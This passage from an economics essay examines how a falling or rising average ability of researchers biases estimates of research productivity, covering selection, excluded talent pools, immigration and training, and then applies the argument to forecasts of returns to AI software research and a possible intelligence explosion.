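Nir Jaimovich and Sergio Rebelo (2017) worked out how extreme inequality would affect growth in *Nonlinear Effects of Taxation on Growth*. They wanted to explain why countries with moderately different tax rates grow at similar rates, even though very high taxes on innovation seem to do great damage. Their model combines Romer's growth model, in which φ is 1, with a choice between working for a wage and becoming an innovator. The ability to innovate follows a Pareto distribution across people.

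A tax on innovators' profits first drives out the least able innovators, who were barely better off innovating than working for a wage, so growth hardly changes. The most able earn so much more from innovating that they continue even when taxes are fairly high. Growth drops sharply only when taxes become high enough to drive them out too.

A simplified version of the model shows how much the effect of a tax depends on the tail index. Suppose wages stay fixed and the government takes a fraction τ of innovators' profits. The minimum ability at which innovation is worthwhile then rises in proportion to 1/(1 − τ), and effective research labour is proportional to (1 − τ)^(a−1), where a is the tail index. The table gives the effect of a 30% tax on an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

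| Pareto index | Innovators who leave | Fall in effective research labour | Growth after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 51% | 1.0% |

With an index of 1.1, the economy loses a third of its innovators but growth barely slows. With an index of 3, growth halves, partly because the remaining innovators are less exceptional and partly because more people are close to the threshold and leave. At the indices of 2 to 3 that Bertolotti and colleagues found among professors, losing marginal innovators would therefore slow growth considerably, though commercial innovators may differ from professors.

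The result also requires the least able innovators to leave first. If the best innovators could earn even more in finance, as Dev could in the earlier example of Roy's model, a tax on innovation might drive them out first. The model also assumes that the Ortega hypothesis is false, because in it the best innovators do not depend on the rest. Finally, the effect on long-run growth depends on φ being 1. With a lower φ, the only permanent loss would be in the level of technology.

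### Large fields and the uptake of new ideas

Additional researchers could also slow progress even if they are as able as existing ones, because other scientists have limited time to read their work. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear each year, readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know, so promising new ideas struggle to get enough attention to develop.

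Chu and Evans found that as fields grew, citations went increasingly to papers that were already well known, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less disruptive.

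This is another reason to be careful about inferring ability from citations, since the same scientists would have more unequal citation records in a larger field. But Chu and Evans's evidence is also based on citations, and large fields may differ from small ones in other ways. For example, a mature field might have a stable list of most-cited papers because it has a few excellent standard methods that nobody needs to replace.

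If crowding slows the uptake of ideas, it resembles duplication more than falling ability, because it depends on the number of papers in a field rather than on the research share. Raising the entry threshold would help only by reducing the number of papers. Moving some researchers into new, smaller fields could relieve the crowding without reducing the number of researchers.

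## When expansion need not lower quality

Average ability falls when a society fills new research posts from further down the same pool of people. It need not fall if the pool also grows to include women, people from poor families or foreigners who would not have become researchers before. Better training or a better match between scientists and jobs could also make up for weaker selection.

### Opening a second pool

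Suppose a country has two groups of 100,000 workers each, and research ability follows the same Pareto distribution, with an index of 2, in both. The country employs 1,000 researchers, all from the first group, because the second group cannot enter the profession. The table shows what happens as the number of posts grows, both if the second group remains excluded and if it is admitted.

| Research posts | Who can apply | Share of eligible workers in research | Average ability | Effective research labour |
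|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | First group | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | First group | 1.5% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 1,500 | Both groups | 0.75% | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| 2,000 | Both groups | 1% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3,000 | Both groups | 1.5% | 0.82 | 2.45 |

If all 1,500 posts are open to everyone, the country has 50% more researchers and their average ability is 15% higher, but 250 of the original researchers lose their places to more able people from the second group. If all 1,000 original researchers keep their jobs and the 500 new posts go to the best of the second group, the average still rises by 14%.

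Average ability rises as long as the number of eligible people grows faster than the number of posts. The gain happens only once, and after both groups can apply, further expansion lowers the average as it did before.

### Missing inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes.

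Differences in talent, as far as early test scores measure them, explain less than half of the gap in patenting between children from richer and poorer families. According to People's Policy Project's *The Case for Cash Transfers Gets a Boost* (2017), mathematics scores in third grade, at about age eight, account for 31% of the gap, and scores in eighth grade account for 48%. The increase suggests that poorer children fall behind during their school years. If so, a university or company that starts recruiting them as adults will find fewer candidates ready for research than their scores at age eight would suggest.

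Bell and his co-authors attribute much of the remaining gap to exposure, meaning contact with inventors during childhood. They calculate that moving a child from a neighbourhood at the 25th percentile of innovation per head to one at the 75th would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research suggests early exposure to innovation is more effective than financial incentives in stimulating innovation*. Gunn's *What explains who becomes an inventor* reports that children whose parents hold patents in a subclass such as amplifiers are more likely to patent in that subclass than in another. Girls respond to female inventors, and the gender gap would halve if girls were as exposed to female inventors as boys are to male ones. Children are unlikely to inherit a talent specific to amplifiers, so these patterns favour exposure over ability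 as the explanation.

The missing inventors would probably have been about as good, on average, as the existing ones. Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, reports in a summary that women, minorities and people from low-income families are as under-represented among star inventors as among inventors in general. If barriers only made it harder to become an inventor, the most able people in these groups would be the most likely to overcome them, and the groups would be better represented among the stars.

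If women, minorities and people from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the US innovation rate would quadruple. With four times as many inventors of the same average ability, effective labour would also quadruple. It would only double if the country instead quadrupled the number of inventors by recruiting further down the ability ranking in a single pool with a Pareto index of 2.

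This calculation is optimistic because Bell and his co-authors assume that a child's opportunities are unrelated to the child's capacity to innovate. If high-earning parents also pass on some of that capacity, there are fewer missing inventors than the calculation implies. Holding a patent is also a narrower achievement than having a research career, since many scientists never file one.

### How much the United States has already gained

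Some of these barriers have fallen. A century ago, white men made up about 96% of US inventors, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tapping More People's Capacity to Innovate Can Help States Thrive*. Men of all races still make up about 82%.

Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2019) estimated how falling barriers affected the whole US economy. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Differences between groups in innate talent for these professions probably did not change, so many able women and black men must have been working in other jobs in 1960. In their model, a better allocation of talent explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in market output per person over that period.

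That estimate covers all occupations, so it doesn't measure the gain in research alone. Their model also assumes that ability follows a Fréchet distribution. Ekerdt and Wu rejected the family this distribution belongs to because it fixes the strength of selection in advance.

Ekerdt and Wu collected figures on college attendance and careers that allow a more direct calculation for research itself. The share of each group's workers who do research is the group's graduate share multiplied by the fraction of its graduates in research.

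| Group | In research, 1960 | In research, 2021 | Share of all researchers, 1960 | Share of all researchers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 42% |
| White women | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9% | 19% |
| Other men | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4% | 25% |
| Other women | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1% | 15% |

White men fell from 86% of researchers to 42% as the country recruited more from other groups. But a much larger share of white men also became researchers, so research became less selective among them too. Ekerdt and Wu also find that researchers' pay became more dispersed within each of these groups, as we would expect if each group became less selected.

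Opening research to more people made the dilution less severe but did not prevent it. If the other three groups had kept their 1960 rates, the country would have needed 6.4% of white men to work in research to reach the same research share in 2021. With a Pareto index of 2, and sorting purely by ability, the average ability of white male researchers would then have fallen by 58% instead of 38%.

### Olympiad contestants from poorer countries

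Talented people can also be missing from research because of where they were born. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where everyone works on the same problems. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries.

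The contest scores make this unusually good evidence because they let Agarwal and Gaule compare people who had already shown the same ability, while most comparisons between countries mix differences in talent with differences in schooling. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that, across the range of scores, contestants from high-income countries were generally the most likely to later earn a mathematics PhD, and those from low-income countries the least likely. Agarwal and Gaule also conclude that other mathematicians cannot easily replace the lost work, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*.

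However, the contestants are a tiny group whose talent had already been identified. The data omit gifted children whose schools never entered a contest, so the results may understate how much talent is wasted. The contestants were also far above the threshold for entering research, so the results don't show how good the typical additional researcher from a poor country would be.

### Research outside the rich countries

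A country may have few researchers because it admits only the very best, or because few of its able people ever get the chance to do research. Expansion lowers average ability quickly in the first case and perhaps not at all in the second. The olympiad results suggest that many poor countries are in the second case. China and India have about 1.4 billion people each, so even a modest increase in the share of their people who do research adds a great many researchers. In his review of economic growth, Jones suggested that the rise of research in such countries could help offset slower growth elsewhere.

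This is a problem for estimates that use data from one country. American technology depends on ideas from all over the world, so the research effort behind US productivity growth includes the work of foreign researchers. If their average ability changed differently from American researchers', correcting only the American numbers gives the wrong φ.

In the earlier US calculation, the number of researchers rose sixfold, effective labour tripled, and the correction for ability raised the long-run growth forecast by a factor of about 1.6. Suppose an equally large group abroad starts with the same ability and also grows sixfold, but its average ability does not fall. The combined headcount still rises sixfold, but combined effective labour rises 4.5-fold, so the correction shrinks to a factor of about 1.2. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year for 57 years, including the group abroad lowers the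 implied φ from −0.3 to −0.8.

Ekerdt and Wu's data on other countries cover 18 OECD members, but not China or India. Research expanded in these OECD countries much as it did in the United States, so average ability probably fell there too. The foreign group in the example, whose average ability has not been lowered by expansion, would have to come from outside these countries.

### Immigration into American research

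Because of immigration, the American figures include part of the foreign pool. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) report that the number of immigrant scientists in the United States rose from 3.4 million in 2003 to 5.2 million in 2013. Foreign-born students earned 46% of the STEM PhDs that American institutions awarded in 2021, according to the Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration*, and at least 70% of international students intend to stay.

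Ekerdt and Wu's narrower definition of a researcher gives the following picture.

| | 1970 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born share of the labour force | 6% | 18% |
| Foreign-born share of researchers | 13% | 31% |
| Foreign-born workers who do research | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| US-born workers who do research | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Immigrants supplied nearly half of the growth in the research share. But the share of US-born workers in research almost doubled, so the threshold fell for them too, despite immigration.

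More able immigrants could still have raised the average. In Ekerdt and Wu's extreme case, which assumes that ability accounts for every gap between immigrants and US-born workers, average ability in 2021 would be about 9% higher than in their basic model.

Pay may be a poor guide to immigrants' ability, though. Times Higher Education's *Migrant academics more prolific than US colleagues but paid less* (2018) describes a study of people who received US doctorates between 1995 and 2003. The foreign-born researchers produced more articles, conference papers and patents on average than their American peers but earned less. An estimate based on pay would miss some of their contribution, so 9% is not a strict upper limit.

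Immigration can also change who else enters research. *Does Immigration Affect whether U.S. Natives Major in a STEM Field?* finds that immigration slightly reduces the fraction of US-born students who choose STEM majors. Average ability rises if the students who turn away are the weaker candidates, but falls if they are the strongest, who have the best alternatives. Borjas and Doran's study of Soviet mathematicians found that competition from immigrants pushed out some of the weaker Americans, but those mathematicians were already working in the field rather than choosing a degree.

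Immigration also depends on visa policy from year to year, unlike the removal of a legal barrier at home. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) estimate that a sustained one-third cut in foreign STEM graduates from US universities would shrink the high-skilled STEM workforce by more than 6%, and by more than 11% among people with PhDs. If employers filled those posts with US-born candidates, they would have to take lower-ranked US-born candidates than they hire now.

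When a scientist moves to another country, the number of scientists in the world stays the same, so global research gains only if the migrant achieves more there than at home. The lower output of olympiad contestants from poor countries suggests that many would.

### The value added by doctoral training

Two equally promising people may become very different researchers if one is better trained. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) measures the effect of training using applicants to the economics PhD programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Leading programmes admit the best applicants, so their graduates would do well even if the teaching added nothing. The paper therefore compares people whom MIT's admissions committee had ranked similarly and who had applied to similar sets of schools.

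The committee's rankings predicted research success very well, and controlling for them removed a substantial part of the gap between programmes. But graduates of eight leading schools still produced 60% to 75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other US schools. The differences among the eight were fairly small.

This is a large effect, but giving everyone the better training would not double average output. Suppose one researcher in five attends a leading programme and produces 1.75 units of research, while everyone else produces 1. The average is 1.15. If everyone received the better training, the average would rise to 1.75, a gain of 52%.

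It is also doubtful that the advantage would survive such an expansion. It was greatest for publications in the top five economics journals, which print a limited number of papers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from taking places that other economists would have filled, and that part would disappear if every programme offered the same training. Supervisors also have limited time. However, Angrist and his colleagues found no sign that classmates or connections with journal editors explained the advantage, so admitting somewhat weaker students need not harm the other students' training.

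Expansion may also add places only at weaker programmes. If the total number of students in the example doubles while the number at leading schools stays the same, average output falls from 1.15 to about 1.08 even if the new students are just as talented. This loss from weaker training would add to any effect of weaker selection. Leading schools may also cut enrolment in response to the 2025 increase in the tax on university endowments. A student who goes to another US school instead would produce about 40% less on these estimates.

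Denmark's doctoral reform is the closest thing to a test of whether training can maintain quality during rapid expansion. Its larger cohorts produced less innovation per person, so their training did not make up for the change in who entered.

Over a longer period, schooling may have improved more. *Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000* estimates that a fall in students' average ability at each level of education lowered wages at that level by 31 to 58 percentage points. American graduates' wages still rose over those decades. Better education may have contributed, but so could better technology or greater demand for skills, and wage data alone are not enough to separate their effects.

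### Putting scientists in the right jobs

A society could also get more from its existing researchers by identifying the good ones more reliably. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024) studied the first large citation index, which appeared in the 1960s. For technical reasons, it covered only some journals and years, so universities could see only some of a scientist's citations. Hager and his co-authors compared how well the visible and hidden citations predicted scientists' careers.

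By making citations visible, the citation index strengthened the match between highly cited scientists and highly ranked departments. Those who gained most included scientists from minorities and "hidden stars", who were highly cited but worked in lower-ranked departments. Before the index, a department might not have known how influential a distant scientist's work was.

Better information changes who gets which job, but better matching raises total output only if able scientists benefit more from a good department than less able ones do. Otherwise, one scientist's gain is offset by another's loss. Visible citations also affected promotions and grants, which could let early recognition lead to further recognition.

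Metrics might help more if they improved decisions about who enters research. In the earlier log-normal example with σ = 1, raising the correlation between selection and ability from 0.5 to 0.56 would keep average ability constant while the research share doubled from 1% to 2%. But citations exist only for people who have already published, so they come too late for most entry decisions. A larger field may also make them a worse guide to ability.

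### What it would take to offset a halving

If selection has halved average ability, something else must double it to restore the original level. The table shows what that would require. The first row uses a Pareto index of 2, and the last uses the log-normal example.

| Possible offset | What would double average ability | Size of the effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting excluded groups | Four times as many eligible people for the same number of researchers | At most 1.6 times as many from ending barriers of race and sex in the 1960 workforce |
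| Immigration | Foreign-born researchers, at 31% of the total, who are 4.2 times as able as US-born ones | About 9% in Ekerdt and Wu's extreme case |
| Training | Twice the output from people of the same talent | 60% to 75% for graduates of leading economics programmes |
| Better selection | A correlation with ability of 0.83 instead of 0.5 | No estimate for entry into research |

The first row is based on white men's 61% share of the labour force in 1960. Even if only white men could have become researchers then, opening the profession fully would have made the pool 1.6 times as large and raised average ability by 28%. The potential gain is larger when class barriers are also counted. The fourfold increase in innovation that Bell and colleagues calculated corresponds to a pool four times as large, which would be just enough to double average ability if the number of inventors stayed the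 same. But this is an estimate of what the country could still gain by removing barriers, so that gain cannot have offset a past decline.

None of the mechanisms seems large enough alone, but several together might be. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate cannot settle this, because they assume that the distribution of ability stayed the same. They had little choice, since pay depends on a person's ability multiplied by the pay rate per unit of ability. If average pay doubles, either average ability or the pay rate may have doubled.

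Suppose better training had made everyone twice as able since 1960. In logarithms, this adds the same amount to every person's ability, so it would not change the spread of log pay, the percentage pay gap between researchers who leave and those who stay, or anyone's choice of career. The whole improvement would appear in the model as a higher pay rate, and estimated average ability would still halve, even though researchers in 2021 would be as able on average as those in 1960.

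If researchers' average ability had not fallen, a sixfold increase in their number would have raised effective research labour sixfold instead of threefold, and productivity growth would still not have increased. The lower value of φ would then be right after all, and so would the lower forecast of long-run growth, unless training kept improving indefinitely.

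## Estimating returns to AI research from counts of human researchers

Uncertainty about researchers' ability also affects forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters estimate how quickly AI software improves as research effort grows, and they usually measure effort by counting researchers. If the researchers' average ability changed, these estimates are biased.

The number they are after is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research input doubles. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more hardware, such as better training methods and data. In the notation of the idea production function,

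r = λ / (1 − φ)

The same ratio determines long-run growth in the whole economy. There, Bloom and his co-authors' φ of −2.1 implies an r of about 0.32 if λ is 1.

### Why 1 is the threshold

When people do the research, a discovery does little to increase the number of researchers. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how fast improvements get harder to find.

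Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the hardware can then run two researchers. The table continues the example for two rates at which improvements get harder.

| AI researchers | Papers for the next doubling, if each needs 3 times as many | Months | Papers for the next doubling, if each needs 1.5 times as many | Months |
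|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (r = 0.63), the work required grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many (r = 1.71), the workforce grows faster than the work required.

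The general condition follows from the growth formula. With fixed hardware, effective research labour is proportional to the quality of software, A, so

growth of software ∝ A^(φ−1) · A^λ = A^(λ − (1−φ))

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than 1 − φ, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Taken literally, the formula then implies infinite progress in a finite time (eight months in the toy example). But r would have to fall as software approached physical limits.

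Progress can still be fast for a while if r is slightly below 1. If r is 0.7, λ is 1, and software takes a month to double the first time, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

### Estimates from chess, computer vision and other software

On a steady growth path, the balance condition gives a simple way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of effective research labour

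Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared this simple division with more careful statistical methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they used an estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers that a publication database had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

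| Field | What improved | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Computing power needed to play at a given strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Computing power needed for training | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of experience needed | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
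| Logic-problem solvers | Speed | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Speed | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals. They are wide because Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they could not check whether the model fitted. The high figure for logic solvers is especially doubtful because Erdil and colleagues inferred that field's rate of progress from Moore's law and a published statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

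Chess has much better data, with 255 measurements of the engine's strength. The engine's software efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The full statistical model gives about a third of that, because chess was not on a steady growth path. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the most weight on the chess estimate because of its data, although computer vision is a more natural comparison for modern AI.

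Even a precise estimate above 1 in one of these fields would not show that automated AI research accelerates. The feedback loop depends on how much compute a trained AI system needs to run, whereas the computer-vision figure measures how much compute researchers need to train one.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer-vision estimate and adjusts it for a future in which AI does all AI research with a fixed amount of hardware.

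| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve AI after its main training, for example through better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

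The first adjustment doubles r by converting higher capability into an equivalent number of extra copies. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two studies of image recognition. Training efficiency doubled every nine months in the study behind the original estimate, but every 16 months in an OpenAI study that held performance fixed. For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude and that r falls steadily to zero as it does.

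Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought assumes a log-uniform distribution over that range, which gives a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. At the median, progress would accelerate slowly at first, with each doubling taking only about 3% less time than the one before, because Forethought assumes strong diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

Forethought describes the exercise as speculative. The final figure depends more on the adjustments than on the original data, and none of the adjustments corrects for researchers' ability.

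### Estimates from 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated from historical data. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back.

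Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a lower figure by counting computing power as a research input alongside people. They have software efficiency tripling each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume total research input also triples. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

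That result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several other published rates, and the next table shows the result of the same division for each.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research if inputs triple each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
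| 3-fold (initial training, used in the main calculation) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.1 |

### How changing ability biases the estimates

Write g_A for the growth rate of software, g_L for the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_q for the growth rate of their average ability. Effective research labour grows at g_L + g_q, so on a steady path

r = g_A / (g_L + g_q)

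Someone who counts heads divides by g_L alone and gets

measured r = g_A / g_L = r · (1 + g_q / g_L)

The measured figure is too low if average ability falls (g_q is negative) and too high if ability rises. We correct it by dividing by 1 + g_q/g_L, the ratio of effective labour's growth rate to the headcount's growth rate.

| Growth of effective labour relative to headcount | True r if measured r is 0.85 | True r if measured r is 1.4 |
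|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 1 (ability constant) | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.71 | 1.17 |

If effective labour grows 0.8 times as fast as the headcount, a field that seemed below the threshold when measured by headcount is above it. The estimate based on effective labour is the relevant one for automated research, because copies of an AI system are all equally able.

Only a change in average ability biases the estimate of r. If AI researchers had always been half as able as they are, the constant χ would absorb the difference and r would be the same. Inexperience therefore matters less than we might expect. At a company that grows two- to threefold a year, at least half of the staff joined within the past year, but that fraction stays the same as long as the growth rate is steady. Inexperience then lowers average ability but doesn't make it keep falling.

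If ability follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a, and a field recruits its s researchers from the top of a fixed pool of people, their average ability is proportional to s^(−1/a), and effective labour grows 1 − 1/a times as fast as the headcount. The ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a tail index of 5. At the indices of 2 to 3 that Bertolotti and colleagues found among professors, the true r would be 1.5 to 2 times the measured r.

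But under these corrections, average ability would have to fall steeply in a field that grew as quickly as computer vision. The simple estimate for that field is 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. That is 9.2 doublings in ten years, or nearly 600 times as many authors. With an index of 2, their average ability would have fallen by 96% over that decade. Even with the ratio of 0.8, it would have fallen by 72%.

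Halving average ability would have a much smaller effect. Software efficiency doubled 13.3 times over the decade. If average ability halved, effective labour doubled 8.2 times instead of 9.2, which raises r from 1.45 to 1.63. If average ability doubled, r falls to 1.31. Average ability would need to have risen about 18-fold for r to be as low as 1.

For the US economy, by contrast, halving ability raised the long-run growth forecast by a factor of about 1.6. The number of researchers there rose only sixfold, so losing one doubling removed a large part of the increase. Staff growth at AI companies is closer to the US case than to computer vision. A company that grows 2.5-fold a year becomes about six times as large in two years, so if average ability halved in that time, the correction would also be about 1.6.

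### Has the average AI researcher become less able?

AI research has grown fast enough that the average quality of its researchers could plausibly have fallen. Author counts also include many people who contribute little, such as students who publish one paper and leave. If such authors make up a growing share, the number of authors grows faster than effective labour.

Pay and prestige may have had the opposite effect. In the earlier example of Roy's model, Dev was the most able researcher and joined last because he could earn so much in finance. If AI companies have raised their pay enough to attract people like him, the newest recruits could be more able than the people already there. The pool of candidates has probably also grown, since students who would once have chosen physics or another branch of computing now choose AI. A company with many more applicants per job can become more selective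 while it grows.

Different measures could even be biased in opposite directions. If companies hire the most able academics, average ability rises at the companies and falls among the people who still publish, although nobody's ability has changed. An estimate based on company staff would then be too high, and one based on authors too low.

None of these estimates of r uses data on AI researchers' backgrounds, pay or output by year of entry. Forethought mentions that average researcher quality may have changed in computer vision, but does not say in which direction. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's point that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one, but do not estimate the difference for AI. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown.

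Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring research input as total spending adjusted for input prices. This would not avoid the problem if average salaries were used as the price of labour, because it would repeat the mistake that Ekerdt and Wu found in the work of Bloom and his co-authors. Dividing by the average salary would be correct if pay had risen only because companies were competing for the same people. If pay had risen because new recruits were abler, dividing by it would leave their greater ability out of the measured input.

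Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, counting researchers separately from engineers. This would at least exclude sales staff and others who do no research. But a senior title may only mean that someone joined early, particularly at a young company.

### Larger sources of error

The choice of whom to count can affect the estimate more than any plausible change in ability. Many of the new authors in computer vision were probably established researchers who had switched to deep learning, so a count based on that tag starts near zero in 2012 and grows very fast. If the relevant group was broader and doubled only every two years, r would be 2.7 instead of 1.45.

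Counts of researchers also miss ideas that come from outside the group being counted. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision that makes very deep networks easier to train. Companies learn from academics and from one another, so a company's software may improve because of work done by people it doesn't employ. If outside research grows more slowly than the company's staff, counting only the staff makes r look too low. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows, in a model of several laboratories, that such exchanges can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even when no laboratory could achieve this alone.

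Headcounts have become less informative because AI systems now do much of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Each employee may therefore account for much more research than before. Counting only people would then understate the growth of research input and make r look too high, whereas dilution makes it look too low.

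Computing power is probably the most serious problem, because it has grown along with the number of researchers. Suppose that research input combines labour and computing power for experiments:

research input = labour^α · computing power^(1−α)

If labour and computing power grow at the same rate, total input also grows at that rate, and dividing software growth by it gives r, the return to both together. Once computing power stops growing, only labour can increase, and the return falls to α times r. Forethought assumes that α is about one-half. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, which would suggest an α of one-third.

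Forethought nevertheless reduces r only from 4 to 3 for this reason. It argues that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs grew along with the available computing power, so past software progress did not depend on researchers running more of these experiments. But if useful experiments must keep growing as models grow, a fixed stock of hardware will allow fewer and fewer of them. Chan and colleagues report that, on that assumption, the limited data would rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

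Historical data can't easily separate the effects of two inputs that grew together. Erdil and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with the US economy, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data were worth about three independent observations. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the inputs, in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but they acknowledge that it would be expensive.

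The correction for ability is also smaller when computing power counts as an input. If labour makes up a third of research input and effective labour grows 0.8 times as fast as the headcount, the correction lowers the growth rate of total input by only 7%. This would raise Cunningham and colleagues' return from 1 to 1.07.

The last table compares these errors by changing one assumption at a time in Forethought's estimate, keeping the same proportional range around each median.

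| Change in assumption | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Researchers' average ability halved over the decade of computer-vision data | 1.3 | 64% |
| Their average ability doubled | 1.1 | 54% |
| Effective labour grew 0.8 times as fast as the headcount | 1.5 | 68% |
| No reduction for the fixed scale of hardware | 2.1 | 84% |
| Full reduction for fixed computing power, α of one-half | 0.8 | 40% |
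| Full reduction for fixed computing power, α of one-third | 0.5 | 21% |

Halving or doubling researchers' ability changes the chance of acceleration by only about five percentage points, whereas the assumptions about hardware and computing power can move it from 21% to 84%. If better data on those inputs put r close to 1, the ability correction could still determine whether r is above or below 1. In chess, for example, the true r would reach 1 if effective research input had grown only about 17% more slowly than the number of tests. Because that estimate counts tests instead of people, the correction would apply if the average proposed change to the engine had become less promising.

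## What changes when researchers can be copied

Every copy of an AI system is as able as the original, so running a thousand copies instead of one doesn't lower average ability, and the composition effect disappears. Duplication (λ below 1) remains, because copies can still try the same idea. Forecasters who base their estimates of diminishing returns on human research may be including both effects, and so underestimating what extra copies would contribute.

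In the earlier examples, doubling a country's population doubled effective research labour, but doubling its research share did not. Running more copies of an AI researcher works like population growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this comparison for gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI researchers. Gains in capability raise the limit on what those researchers can do but do not increase their number. As with people, a fixed population of AI researchers cannot sustain exponential growth when φ is below 1.

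The AI population could grow very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. The number of people needed to sustain Moore's law took more than four decades to grow 18-fold. The true multiple for AI is probably somewhat lower than 18, because part of the growth in effective compute comes from spending more on hardware.

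The composition effect disappears only from the work that AI does. If some research tasks still need people and AI takes them over slowly, those tasks increasingly limit the pace of the whole process. A company might then hire more people to do them, and the new recruits might be less able than the existing staff. Average ability could therefore still matter in a mostly automated laboratory, because it would affect the tasks that limit progress.

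### Thirty researchers in place of one

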